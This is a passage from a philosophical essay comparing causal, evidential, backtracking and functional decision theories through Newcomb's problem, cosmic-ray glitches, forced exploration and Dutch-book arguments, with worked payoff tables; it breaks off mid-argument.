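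*Against Newcomb* (Coelho 2025) recounts how Horgan later restated his case without counterfactuals. The new version relies on what Horgan calls act-independent knowledge. The player knows that her act will match the forecast, and this knowledge doesn't rest on evidence about which act she will choose. If the predictor is perfect, she will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000. She has the power to take either option but not to falsify the forecast, so the best result within her power is $1,000,000.

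A two-boxer can also argue from what is within the player's power. Whatever the box already contains, only two results are still open to her, and taking both boxes gets her the better one. Horgan could not show that one-boxing is the only rational choice, and he came to think that genuine norms of practical reason conflict in this problem.

Coelho objects that nobody could have act-independent knowledge that the forecast and the act will match. The player would have to know both, or know of a mechanism that links them. If the mechanism fixes her act regardless of her deliberation, she has nothing to decide. If it leaves the act open to her deliberation, Coelho argues, she can't know beforehand that the two will match. This last step seems mistaken. Someone can know that the two calculators on opposite sides of the globe will show the same result before she knows what it is. A predictor who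 ran a copy of the robot's program could be right for the same reason, even though the robot's own calculation settles what it does.

### The golf swing

Viger and colleagues base their own defence of backtracking on the claim that a decision is rational only if it coheres with the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions, including earlier ones. In their version of the game, an oracle named Cassandra interviews each player beforehand. The player's psychology shapes both the impression she makes on Cassandra and the choice she makes later. So if a committed one-boxer had taken both boxes, her psychology would have been different, and Cassandra would have noticed.

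Viger and colleagues compare this to golf. Instructors insist on a good follow-through, although it can't affect the ball, which has already left the club. But a golfer can't perform the parts of a swing separately, so she hits the ball well only if her swing is one that will end well. They imagine a golfer with an injured shoulder who reasons like a two-boxer. She thinks that once the ball is in the air, she has already hit it well or badly, and either way she can protect her shoulder by abandoning the swing. Because she plans to do this every time, she keeps hitting bad shots.

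The comparison is a good argument against *planning* to stop the swing. But if a spectator, like the cosmic ray, unexpectedly stopped a golfer's club just after it struck the ball, the ball would fly just as far. The analogy shows that a player can't reliably win $1,001,000 by intending to, which two-boxers can accept, but not what she would have won if she had taken both boxes this once.

Viger and colleagues answer that a last-minute switch would be inconsistent with the player's psychological history, and therefore irrational. They make an exception for the rare games that Cassandra gets wrong. They also agree that if a player fell ill and a friend took her place, the friend should take both boxes, because Cassandra never interviewed her. This concession may extend further than they intend, to a player whose mind was changed after the interview by a glitch that Cassandra couldn't have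 foreseen. That player's choice has as little to do with the interview as the friend's does.

In another of their variations, the lid of the $1,000 box is connected to a trap door under the million, and in 99% of games lifting the lid makes the million drop out of reach. They suspect that few two-boxers would lift it, even if someone had set the mechanism beforehand using a reliable prediction of the player's choice. They are probably right, but causal theorists can explain why, since lifting the lid would *cause* the loss, whereas taking the second box in the ordinary game has no effect on the million. If q is the probability that the trap is set, lifting the lid has an expected value of $1,001,000 − $1,000,000q, so CDT recommends leaving it shut whenever q is above 0.001.

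### Choosing one's innards

An agent can also suppose a different disposition without asking what would have produced it. Anna Salamon described such an agent in a 2009 forum post, *Decision theory*, using Pearl's graphs. Instead of intervening on its act, as a follower of CDT does, this agent intervenes on its "innards", the physical circuitry between its inputs and its outputs. It chooses as follows:

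1. It lists the possible states of its circuitry.
2. For each state, it sets the innards to that state and leaves unchanged the probability of anything they don't affect.
3. It works out the forecast, the act and the winnings that would follow.
4. It picks the state with the best results and does what circuitry in that state would do.

In Newcomb's problem, the innards affect both the act and the forecast. One-boxing circuitry leads the predictor to put in the million, so this agent takes one box. (The post also describes an agent that sets the output of its algorithm, which can affect more than its own circuits.)

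Disruptions cause no difficulty here, because they occur between the agent's innards and its act and keep their usual probability. The agent compares the same averages that the engineers used when deciding what to build. It never has to consider what would happen if it two-boxed by accident, since accidents aren't among its options.

But setting the innards also cuts them off from their own causes. As a comment under the post explains, the agent must treat its innards as uncorrelated with everything that isn't a physical effect of them. If the predictor read the engineers' blueprint instead of examining the robot, the forecast is an effect of the blueprint, not the innards, so an agent of this kind takes both boxes. A thorough backtracker would go back further, suppose a different blueprint, and take one box. Viger and colleagues extend their argument even to predictions from the remote past,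 because they think the predictor must still have detected a causal chain that ends in the player's choice.

### Weighing a glitch against a changed disposition

An agent might be unsure whether a different act would have come from a glitch or from a different disposition. A commenter on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* suggested a form of CDT that allows for both. The agent gives a high probability to the hypothesis that if she were to two-box now, her past disposition was to two-box. She gives a much lower probability to hypotheses on which her act is independent of her past disposition, as it would be if a glitch or a spasm caused it.

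The commenter credited the philosopher Frank Arntzenius with a similar view in 2002, called "counterfactual decision theory", but cited no work. Arntzenius published *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty* that year, but its title refers to a different puzzle, about probability. The attribution is uncertain, so it is safer to treat the proposal as the commenter's.

The comment contains no figures, but they are easy to supply. Suppose a one-boxer gives weight w to "my disposition would have differed" and 1 − w to "a glitch would have occurred", and that the predictor reads only dispositions. With a different disposition she would find the box empty, and after a glitch she would find it full. Two-boxing is therefore worth:

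w × $1,000 + (1 − w) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000w

One-boxing is what she is disposed to do, so it is worth $1,000,000. It is the better choice whenever w is above 0.001.

| Weight on a different disposition (w) | Value of two-boxing | Compared with one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 more |
| 0.001 | $1,000,000 | the same |
| 0.01 | $991,000 | $9,000 less |
| 0.5 | $501,000 | $499,000 less |
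| 1 | $1,000 | $999,000 less |

The top row agrees with the small miracle, and the bottom row agrees with Horgan's backtracking. The threshold is the same for a two-boxer like Tamara, who is sure of $1,000 if she takes both boxes and values one-boxing at $1,000,000w. The formula for two-boxing is the same as the one for the trap door, with w in place of q, so an agent who follows this rule treats the possibility of a different disposition as she would treat a trap under the million.

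Choosing w is harder. Subtracting the chance of a glitch from one doesn't give the right weight, because even a very rare glitch may be the most likely way for a reliable agent to act out of character. One could instead compare how often faulty builds and glitches occur. Suppose the factory mistakenly builds one two-boxer in every million robots, and rays disrupt one game in a billion. A faulty build is then about a thousand times as common as a disruption by a ray, so w is about 0.999 and two-boxing is worth about $2,000. But engineers who have inspected this robot know that it isn't one of the faulty ones. If they hold that knowledge fixed, a ray is the only remaining explanation, and w is zero. They therefore have to decide whether the supposition may change the robot's program before they can choose the weight, but the weight was supposed to settle that question.

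Lewis's view of vagueness creates a further problem. If context determines which reading is correct, there may be no unknown fact whose probability is w. John Collins raises a related question about similarity between worlds in general. Worlds can be alike in some respects and unlike in others, and anyone who wants counterfactuals to support objective claims about causes has to say how to weigh those respects.

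A defender can reply that the exact weight hardly matters. Someone who gives 99% of the weight to a glitch should still take one box, since two-boxing is then worth only $991,000. This will persuade people who regard w as a rough estimate, but not causal theorists, who set w at zero on principle because the contents of the box are not an effect of the act.

### Acting for the sake of the past

The complaint behind that principle is that a backtracker acts for the sake of a past that is already settled. She gives up $1,000 today so that the predictor will have filled the box yesterday. The story of Jim and Jack shows how this can go wrong. Suppose Jim stands at Jack's door and reasons that if he asked for help, there would have been no quarrel, so Jack would help him. He knocks, and Jack, who remembers the quarrel, sends him away. Lewis considers whether Jim loses anything through his pride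 and answers that he doesn't, because asking would be useless. To work out what Jim would gain by asking, we hold the quarrel fixed. Kment's rule about facts that the decision doesn't causally affect gives the same result.

John Martin Fischer thinks a two-boxer can grant that the backtracking counterfactuals are true and still rely on the argument that two-boxing pays more whatever the box contains. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that this fails. Fischer later replied that the actual past limits a person's free choices. Viger and colleagues answer that his reasoning still needs the choice and the forecast to be independent, which they deny for any rational player.

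Backtrackers can point out that Jim knows about the quarrel, whereas the player doesn't know what is in the box. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Viger and colleagues quote, thought that once she has taken one box, she may be entitled to say that she would have got more by taking both, but he regarded this as a remark about how we use counterfactuals. He thought that before choosing, she would be foolish to ignore the high probability that if she takes both boxes, she will get only $1,000. But "if she takes both" is an indicative supposition, so his argument supports EDT more directly than it supports backtracking.

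*Two-boxing is irrational* sticks to subjunctive conditionals. Before she chooses, the player can say "If I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted that I would", and she can say the same about two-boxing. Gibbard and Harper's reading rules out backtracking, so one of these sentences must be false, even if the predictor is always right. The paper expresses doubt that English conditionals work this way.

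Backtracking also gives the intuitive answer to Ahmed's bet on the past, in which CDT recommends that a woman raise her arm even though she is sure to lose $1 by doing so. *Causal Decision Theory is false* argues that CDT gives this advice because it considers only an act's effects and not its causes. A backtracker reasons that if the woman raised her arm, the state of the universe yesterday would have to have been different and she would lose the bet, so she should keep her arm down.

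However, a one-boxer who backtracks needs a past that differs in the particular respect that the predictor examined. Dorr also lets the past vary, but perhaps only in the arrangement of some atoms, which may not help the one-boxer.

The comparison with Jim is also harder to dismiss when an agent knows itself well. A robot that has read its own program knows that it is a one-boxer as surely as Jim knows about the quarrel. To conclude that two-boxing would bring only $1,000, it has to suppose that its program is different. Gibbard and Harper put a human player in a similar position by letting her look into the opaque box before she chooses. Viger and colleagues object that this game may be incoherent, because a defiant player could look and then always do the opposite of what Cassandra predicted. If such players are too rare to spoil Cassandra's record, Viger and colleagues still think one-boxing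 is the best strategy. A player who follows it will sometimes see the million dollars in the opaque box and still not take the other $1,000.

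## The counterfactual as a different result of the same reasoning

A robot that has read its own program can suppose that the same program, unchanged, gives a different answer. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) bases a theory of choice on this supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares later developed it into functional decision theory. In both theories, the agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results. When it supposes a different output, it also supposes that every other machine running the same computation gives that output, and that every accurate prediction of the computation changes to match.

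### One output in two places

Yudkowsky argues for this with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, which are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both and has heard that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She hasn't worked it out, so she gives each number a 50% chance. She still expects the two calculators to agree. If she had inspected two dice as thoroughly before they were rolled, she would learn nothing more about one from seeing how the other landed. She might pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186, but she wouldn't pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if it shows 669,186 and the one on Neptune shows 669,168.

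A graph of physical causes can't represent this expectation, because she already knows all the relevant physical facts. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The variable stands for something the observer doesn't know, not a physical cause, but her ignorance of it behaves like ignorance of a common cause. Once she learns the product, her remaining doubts about the two screens, such as whether stray radiation has struck a circuit, are independent.

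### Where the ray enters the graph

The same graph works for the robot and a predictor who runs a copy of its program. It has three main variables, and the ray affects only one of them:

- output of the program → forecast → contents of the box
- output of the program → act
- ray → act

The act matches the output unless a ray strikes, in which case the robot does the opposite. That gives four combinations:

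| Output of the program | Does a ray strike? | Act | Opaque box | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One box" | No | Takes one | Full | $1,000,000 |
| "One box" | Yes | Takes both | Full | $1,001,000 |
| "Both boxes" | No | Takes both | Empty | $1,000 |
| "Both boxes" | Yes | Takes one | Empty | $0 |

"I decide to take both boxes" and "a ray makes me take both boxes" are therefore different suppositions. Deciding changes the output and with it the forecast, while a ray changes only the act. A functional agent compares only outputs, and assumes that rays strike with their usual probability whichever output it considers. It gets the same averages the engineers found when they compared dispositions, so "one box" is better however common rays are. If the predictor can foresee rays, the graph needs an arrow from the ray to the forecast, but "one box" is still better as long as rays strike in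 fewer than half of all games. Yudkowsky thinks a good theory should work this way, since the difference between a probability of zero and one of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ should hardly ever change what an agent does.

The location of the noise can matter more than its size. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the opponent does what the agent's algorithm selects 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Then the output "cooperate" is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and "defect" is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is better only if the opponent matches more than 75% of the time.

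Now suppose that the opponent is a flawless copy and the agent's own act goes wrong 20% of the time. The two acts still match in 80% of games, but deciding to cooperate is now worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, because the agent exploits a cooperating copy when it slips. Deciding to defect is worth only 0.8. When the noise affects only its own act, the agent should cooperate at any error rate.

The post *Decision theory* explains that an agent that sets its output will cooperate with another that runs the same algorithm, even if neither can scan the other. An agent that intervenes on its physical make-up won't cooperate, because its circuits have no effect on the other agent's. The output-setting agent also takes one box if the predictor read the engineers' blueprint, because the blueprint specifies the same computation.

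Not every correlation works like this. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between two systems that compute the same function "subjunctive dependence", and contrast it with coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, imagining that one is green doesn't change the color of the other. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the distinction to a hypothetical case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The lesion doesn't run or predict the agent's reasoning, so changing the output of that reasoning doesn't change the chance of cancer. An agent who enjoys smoking should therefore smoke, although under the simplest form of EDT she should not.

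The theory also gives a definite recommendation when both boxes are transparent. The agent considers what its program outputs on *seeing a full box*. Suppose the predictor is right about this output 99% of the time, and the agent takes both boxes whenever it sees an empty one. An agent that leaves the $1,000 when it sees a full box then gets $990,010 on average, and one that takes it gets $11,000. So the theory recommends leaving the $1,000, even though the agent can already see the million. Schwarz finds advice like this insane, because the agent can see what is in the box and an empty one is no longer a possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who would take the $1,000 hardly ever get to see a full box.

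### Impossible interventions

Functional theorists also use the graph to criticize CDT. A causal theorist supposes that the robot takes both boxes by cutting the arrow from the output to the act and setting the act to "both", while leaving the output and the forecast at "one box". Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator adds 6288 and 1048 and shows 3159, while the sum is still 7336. Yudkowsky calls the imagined world visibly inconsistent because the robot and the predictor's copy carry out the same computation but get different results.

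But this combination is in the second row of the table. If a ray strikes, the robot takes both boxes even though the output is "one box", and this breaks no law of logic or arithmetic. A calculator can show 3159 if something hits its circuits. There is a contradiction only if we add that both machines are working properly. For an agent that is only nearly certain to carry out its decision, CDT's intervention describes an unlikely event. A better objection for functional theorists is that this is the wrong event to consider, since a robot choosing between one box and two isn't choosing whether a ray will strike.

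In Yudkowsky's account, the timeless theorist invites the causal theorist to try the other option once, out of curiosity. If the robot tried its own other option this way, its curiosity would be part of its reasoning, so the predictor's copy would be curious too and the robot would find the opaque box empty. The causal theorist instead proposes a test in which a force unknown to the predictor presses the button, and the robot would then collect $1,001,000. Each experiment confirms its proposer's prediction because the first produces the act through the agent's reasoning and the second produces it from outside.

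Schwarz rejects the charge for another reason. He says that when causal theorists ask what would happen if a player took one box, they imagine that her decision function outputs one-boxing, not that it outputs two-boxing and she takes one box anyway while in full control of her behaviour. He adds that Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms formulated CDT without impossible propositions, and that even Pearl's method plausibly doesn't need them for ordinary options.

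This is a good answer if a decision function is a fact about someone's brain, because the brain could have worked differently. If it is a mathematical function with a fixed output, a player who arrives at the other answer has either miscalculated or used a different function. The predictor's copy still computes the original function, so its answer doesn't change. A causal theorist can accept this, but her counterfactual then involves something close to a malfunction, as the small miracle did.

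Yudkowsky and Soares think such suppositions can lead to bad decisions, and illustrate this with a story adapted from Gibbard and Harper. Death has perfectly predicted whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. She values survival at $1,000,000, and the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin that even Death can't predict, which would give her a 50% chance of escaping. CDT treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so wherever she expects Death to be, at least one city seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival. The coin therefore doesn't seem worth a dollar, so she turns it down and dies. Schwarz says that most causal theorists would deny that CDT goes wrong in well-known cases of this kind.

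### An output the program doesn't have

Functional theorists also have an impossibility to explain. If the robot's program outputs "one box" on a certain input, it does so as a matter of logic, and there is no possible world in which the same program, run correctly on the same input, outputs anything else. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible if-clause a counterpossible. A logical counterfactual is a counterpossible because it supposes that a fixed computation had a different output.

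Yudkowsky admits that his agent imagines an impossible world for every option except the one it will choose. He replies that the agent doesn't yet know which option that is. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false. He argues that a deciding agent is in the same position as long as it allows even a tiny possibility that further thought will change its answer.

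The robot may give itself one chance in a billion of taking both boxes, because a cosmic ray might disrupt its circuits, and still be certain that its program outputs "one box". Once the robot or an engineer has worked through the program, Yudkowsky's defence no longer covers the supposition that the output is "both boxes".

Soares and Fallenstein show how this can go wrong with a procedure that looks for proofs that a given act by a program would lead to a given outcome, starting with the best outcome. Suppose High, Med and Low would bring 3, 2 and 1, and the program under study always selects Low. Since the program provably doesn't select Med, the procedure can prove that selecting Med would bring 3, because anything follows from a provably false assumption. The same feature of logic caused the trouble with the $5 and $10 bills. If the procedure checks Med before High, it will name Med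 as the best act. It avoids this mistake when it analyses itself, provided that arithmetic is consistent, but that doesn't help engineers analysing a finished robot.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a graph that already shows what depends on its output, so it does not have to search for proofs. They have no general method for building such a graph, but they regard this as a technical problem because people manage to think about how others predict them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) restates functional decision theory as a version of CDT that chooses a decision rule instead of an act and uses a logical notion of causation. It concludes that the theory would still need something like a formal account of logical causality. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

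Schwarz is more doubtful, and gives three reasons. When mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows, and every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. A functional agent reasoning this way would have to accept that if its output were "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The agent's probabilities would also violate the usual rules, because it would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. Finally, it is unclear whether the robot's program, if it gave a different output in Newcomb's problem, would still give the same outputs as before in other games. If it wouldn't, the theory might recommend an act in one game because a different act is useful in another.

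I think the third worry is the hardest to dismiss. A graph for a single game can leave out the other games, but somebody has to decide that they don't matter.

### Supposing that one is another kind of agent

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood at all. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this decision problem". Such agents exist in some possible worlds, so the supposition involves no contradiction. (He offers this as a repair to a theory he rejects, and would still take both boxes himself.)

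Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, and they think it gains nothing. The predictor forecast the output of the agent's *actual* function. For the forecast to match the act, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts the actual function treats it as if it behaved like the different one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

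This objection is weaker when the predictor has examined the agent. If the engineers had built another kind of robot, the predictor would have examined that robot and forecast its behaviour correctly, so we need not suppose that it misjudged the old program. The objection is stronger when the other party is a distant, unconnected copy. Supposing that *this* robot is of another kind gives us no reason to suppose that a robot on Neptune is different too, so Schwarz's supposition may not support cooperation between unconnected copies.

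Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make his life miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so the theory recommends that he have children. If we suppose only that he himself is the kind of person who stays childless, his father's choice stays the same, which may be an advantage of this counterfactual.

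An agent that is only nearly certain to carry out its decision needs to know what "chooses" means here. If "chooses" describes a disposition that allows exceptions, a robot struck by a ray is still the same kind of agent, and the two options have the same averages as the two outputs in the table. If "chooses" applies to any agent that ends up taking both boxes, it includes one-boxers that took both because of a ray, and they find the million.

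### Doing without impossible worlds

Another way to avoid logical counterfactuals is to let the program depend on the robot's policy, the complete list of what it would do after each possible observation. One program can't produce two policies. So if the robot's policy had been to take both boxes after reading its program, its engineers would have written a different program, and the robot would have read that one. This counterfactual is consistent, but like backtracking, it changes the past.

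The changed past may be strange. Suppose a robot has learned over many rounds that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. The worlds where it goes right despite this experience might mostly be odd ones where going right pays $100, but those worlds give our robot no reason to go right. A defender can answer that it would be even stranger for a program that correctly maximizes its winnings to output "right".

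A ray can make the robot's act differ from its policy. A robot that has read a one-boxing program and then sees its arm take both boxes has no reason to think it misread the program. The proposal therefore has to be about policies, and a ray leaves the policy, the program and the forecast unchanged.

Counterfactual nonrealists go further and deny that there is any fact about what the robot would have got by taking both boxes. While the robot is still calculating and doesn't know what it will do, it can compare ordinary "if" statements about its options. Once a robot that never malfunctions knows it will take one box, its "if" statements about taking both are true only because the "if" part is false, so they can't help it choose. If rays can strike, these statements still have some content, because the robot knows that its program outputs "one box" and can infer that if it takes both, a ray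 must have struck.

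## Conditioning on an act that only an accident would produce

Under EDT, a robot evaluates each act, including those it won't choose, by conditioning on performing it. If a robot that reliably one-boxes takes both boxes, a cosmic ray has probably hit its circuits. Anything else that tends to follow a hit therefore counts towards the value of taking both boxes, even if it is unrelated to the boxes. This is the cosmic ray problem, and it affects any act that an agent would almost never perform except by accident.

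### Acts with little or no probability

If an act has zero probability, EDT can't assign it a value, because the conditional probability in the formula becomes 0/0. One remedy is to require every available act to have a positive probability. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) do this in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, which studies an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment that contains it. They impose the requirement on the agent's model of the world at every step, since otherwise the agent couldn't deliberate about each act. They accept that the model then disagrees with reality, where the agent follows a fixed policy and will never take some of these acts.

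Some philosophers treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. An act of probability zero can then have a value, but we still need a way to decide what that value should be.

A little uncertainty doesn't always help. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the program choosing between the $5 and $10 bills is only 95% sure that it faces that choice, its self-fulfilling proof can often still work within that 95%.

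Soares and Fallenstein think EDT may use the wrong probabilities even when all of them are positive. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a suboptimal act and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the best act, rays have compromised it and it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, so EDT may rank the suboptimal act first. The conditional probabilities are correct, but they reflect what could cause the act as well as what the act would bring about.

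### A low opinion that sustains itself

The discussion under *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a forum post by Abram Demski, supplies numbers for a case like this. A robot can take a left path, worth 0, or a right path, worth −10. If a cosmic ray hits it, it loses a further 1,000. Demski suggested a chance of one in a million for a ray and one in a billion for exploration, meaning that the robot tries the right path at random. Suppose that every ray sends the robot right and that it otherwise goes left. Then nearly all its trips to the right follow a ray:

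P(ray | right) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.000000001) ≈ 0.999

For EDT, going right is therefore worth about −10 − 0.999 × 1,000 = −1,009. For CDT, it is worth about −10, because going right doesn't cause a ray to strike. Both theories recommend going left despite this difference.

If the right path is instead the better one, worth +10, CDT recommends going right. Under EDT, going right is worth 10 − 999 = −989, so the robot keeps going left. Because it keeps going left, almost nothing but a ray ever sends it right. Its belief that a robot on the right-hand path has almost certainly been hit is true, but only because the robot acts on that belief. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar agent and conclude that it has made a mistake if this reasoning is why it always goes left.

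More exploration would change the robot's mind. Let r be the chance of a ray and x the chance of exploring the right path. Going right is worth

10 − 1,000 × r / (r + x)

which is above zero only if x is more than 99 times r.

| Chance of exploring the right path | Chance of a ray, given right | Value of going right under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.999 | −989 |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | −490 |
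| 99 in a million | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 9.9 |

A second robot with the same program and the same information about rays might start out expecting to go right. Only about one in a million of its trips to the right would come after a ray strike, so EDT would value the right path at 9.999 and the robot would keep taking it. Both robots have accurate beliefs and follow EDT, yet the first gives up 10 units in every game.

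In Newcomb's problem, EDT can give its usual advice to take one box for an irrelevant reason, the cost of repairing cosmic-ray damage. Suppose a robot knows that it is disposed to take one box and that the predictor reads only dispositions. Given that it takes both boxes, a ray has struck and the opaque box is full. If repairs cost D dollars, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 − D, and taking one is worth $1,000,000. EDT recommends one-boxing only if repairs cost more than $1,000. If they are cheaper, EDT recommends taking both boxes, and a robot that followed this advice would no longer be disposed to take one. The usual EDT argument for one-boxing assumes that the agent can still learn about the prediction from its choice. Ellery Eells, whom Soares and Fallenstein cite, used a similar point to defend EDT. He argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge usually won't choose an act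 just because it would be good news.

### Forced exploration

In forced exploration, designers make an agent take each available act with some small probability, regardless of which act it thinks is best. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that plays many similar games can then learn from experience what each act leads to. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, because otherwise it might treat those games as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. They suggest implementing this with a rule that whenever the agent is too sure of what it will do, it does something else.

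In the version with a good right-hand path, exploring once in 1,000 games is enough to correct the robot. If the right path were worth −10 after all, exploring this often would lower the robot's average payoff by only a hundredth of a unit per game.

Other mistakes would do far more harm. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski notes that an agent with forced exploration would eventually press a button that destroyed the world, if there were one. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing the button at each choice, it would be more than 99% likely to press it within 5,000 choices. Demski would rather have agents experiment only when they expect to gain more from the information than they lose by getting it. That is safer, but it wouldn't help the robot that keeps going left, because the robot already knows what both paths and a ray are worth and has nothing to gain from an experiment.

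An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from safe exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone occasionally explores. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if she could get away with it. An exploratory theft might pay very well, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may see no sense in punishing a one-off anomaly. But an agent that concluded that stealing pays, and stole regularly, wouldn't get the job.

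The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a robot usually takes one box, and the predictor forecasts its usual act and ignores exploration. When the robot explores by taking both boxes, it finds $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than it normally gets. If it bases its choice on recent games, it will switch to taking both boxes and start getting $1,000. When it then explores by taking one box, it finds nothing, which seems to confirm that two-boxing is better. Although every observation was accurate, the robot's usual winnings have dropped from $1,000,000 to $1,000. If the predictor had also foreseen the exploratory acts, the robot would have found $1,000,000 whenever it took one box, and it would have learned to take one box.

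An agent that explores learns what happens when it takes an act unpredictably. That is close to the small-miracle counterfactual, and causal theorists may be happy with the result. But when others are predicting its behavior, the agent can't learn this way what would happen if it took the act *regularly*.

### Is the theory at fault, or the beliefs?

Some critics call forced exploration a hack. They think good decisions shouldn't depend on a trembling hand, the game theorist's assumption that a player may make any move by mistake. Trying each machine in a row of slot machines makes sense because early pulls provide information for later ones. A robot that makes only one choice has no later choices to inform, so random acts would serve only to make its conditional probabilities well defined. The critics would rather use the uncertainty an agent already has before it finishes thinking, when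 it might still find a good argument for any of its options.

This natural uncertainty could serve the same purpose as exploration. If the robot gives itself even a 1% chance of being persuaded to go right, then most of the cases in which it goes right involve no ray. EDT then values the right path at about 9.9, which persuades the robot to take it. But a robot that has read its own program, or has nearly finished its calculation, may give itself much less than a 1% chance, and the break-even point is about one in 10,000.

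A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* defended EDT by blaming the agent's beliefs. If an agent is very confident that it will go left and then goes right, its model of the world was wrong, and no decision theory can be expected to work well with a wrong model. The commenter conceded that EDT makes forming an accurate model circular, because the right beliefs about the act depend on the decision, which in turn depends on those beliefs.

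This is a fair defence of EDT when the agent's beliefs turn out to be false. But the robot that expects to go left does go left, and experience gives it no reason to revise anything. A defender would have to say that one accurate set of beliefs is better than another because it leads to better acts, which isn't a reason that EDT provides. (Another possible repair is to condition on the robot's decision instead of its movement, since a ray doesn't affect what the robot decides.)

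### Betting against causal expectations

The arguments so far favor CDT. On the other side, Demski argues in the post that an agent whose causal expectations differ from its conditional ones is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss.

Demski starts with the traveller whom Death is waiting for. Suppose she follows CDT and is equally likely to stay where she is or run to the other city. While choosing, she treats Death's location as independent of her act and gives herself a 50% chance of survival. A bookmaker offers two deals:

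- As part of her choice, she can pay 1 unit for a ticket that pays 3 if she survives.
- Just after she acts, she can receive 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if she survives.

While she is choosing, the ticket seems to be worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she buys it. Once she has acted, she treats her act as evidence of where Death is and expects to die, so the 0.5 looks like free money. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so she loses half a unit whether she lives or dies.

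She can foresee this and will still buy the ticket. The bookmaker will offer the later deal whether she buys it or not, and she knows she will accept. With the later deal fixed, the ticket still seems to add half a unit. She would do better to stop herself from accepting the later deal, but Demski assumes that she can't.

Demski concluded that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones for any act it might perform, and meant this to apply to every kind of counterfactual, including logical ones. The argument doesn't cover acts of probability zero. For other acts, the bookmaker's profit shrinks as the act becomes less likely, so a difference between the two expectations costs the agent very little when the act is very unlikely.

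### The ray as a counterexample

The commenter Diffractor replied with the original version of the two-paths case, where the right path is worth −10. Under EDT, going right is worth about −1,010, because it almost certainly means that a ray has hit the robot, while under CDT it is worth −10. To profit from this gap, the bookmaker seems to need the robot to go right. He could offer a bet that costs 1 unit and pays 12 if the robot goes right and no ray has hit it. But with the bet, going right is worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, more than the 0 for going left. The robot now has a good reason to go right, so going right is no longer evidence of a ray, and the gap disappears. Diffractor concluded that the argument works for the traveller but not for every case where the theories differ.

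Demski's answer was to make the bets too small to affect the choice of path. In Demski's first attempt, the robot lost money only if it went right. The amended bets are:

- Before choosing, the robot can pay a millionth of a unit to receive 2 units if it goes right and a ray has struck.
- While choosing, it can receive a tenth of a millionth in return for a promise to pay 2 units if it goes right and a ray has struck.

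Before the choice, there is a one-in-a-million chance that a ray will send the robot right. A promise of 2 units if it goes right is therefore worth two millionths of a unit, and the robot buys it for one millionth. While choosing, a CDT robot evaluates going left by setting its act to "left", which rules out its having gone right. Promising to pay 2 units if it goes right then seems to cost nothing, so the robot makes that promise in return for 0.1 millionths of a unit. The two promised payments cancel, and the robot is down 0.9 millionths of a unit.

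But these bets work just as well against EDT, so they don't show that CDT is worse. Given that the robot goes left, no ray has sent it right, so an EDT robot also thinks it loses nothing by making the promise, and it too loses 0.9 millionths. Under both theories, the robot evaluates "left" as if it were certain to carry it out, ignoring the one-in-a-million chance that a robot that has chosen left will end up going right. The loss is certain only if the robot must keep its promise after a ray has diverted it. If the ray cancels the promise, the robot keeps the 2 units in exactly the case it was insuring against.

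### A general recipe for the bookmaker

Demski later gave a more rigorous version of the argument. Take any act *a* that the agent might perform, and write cdt(a) and edt(a) for its causal and conditional expectations. Suppose cdt(a) is the higher of the two. The bookmaker then proceeds as follows:

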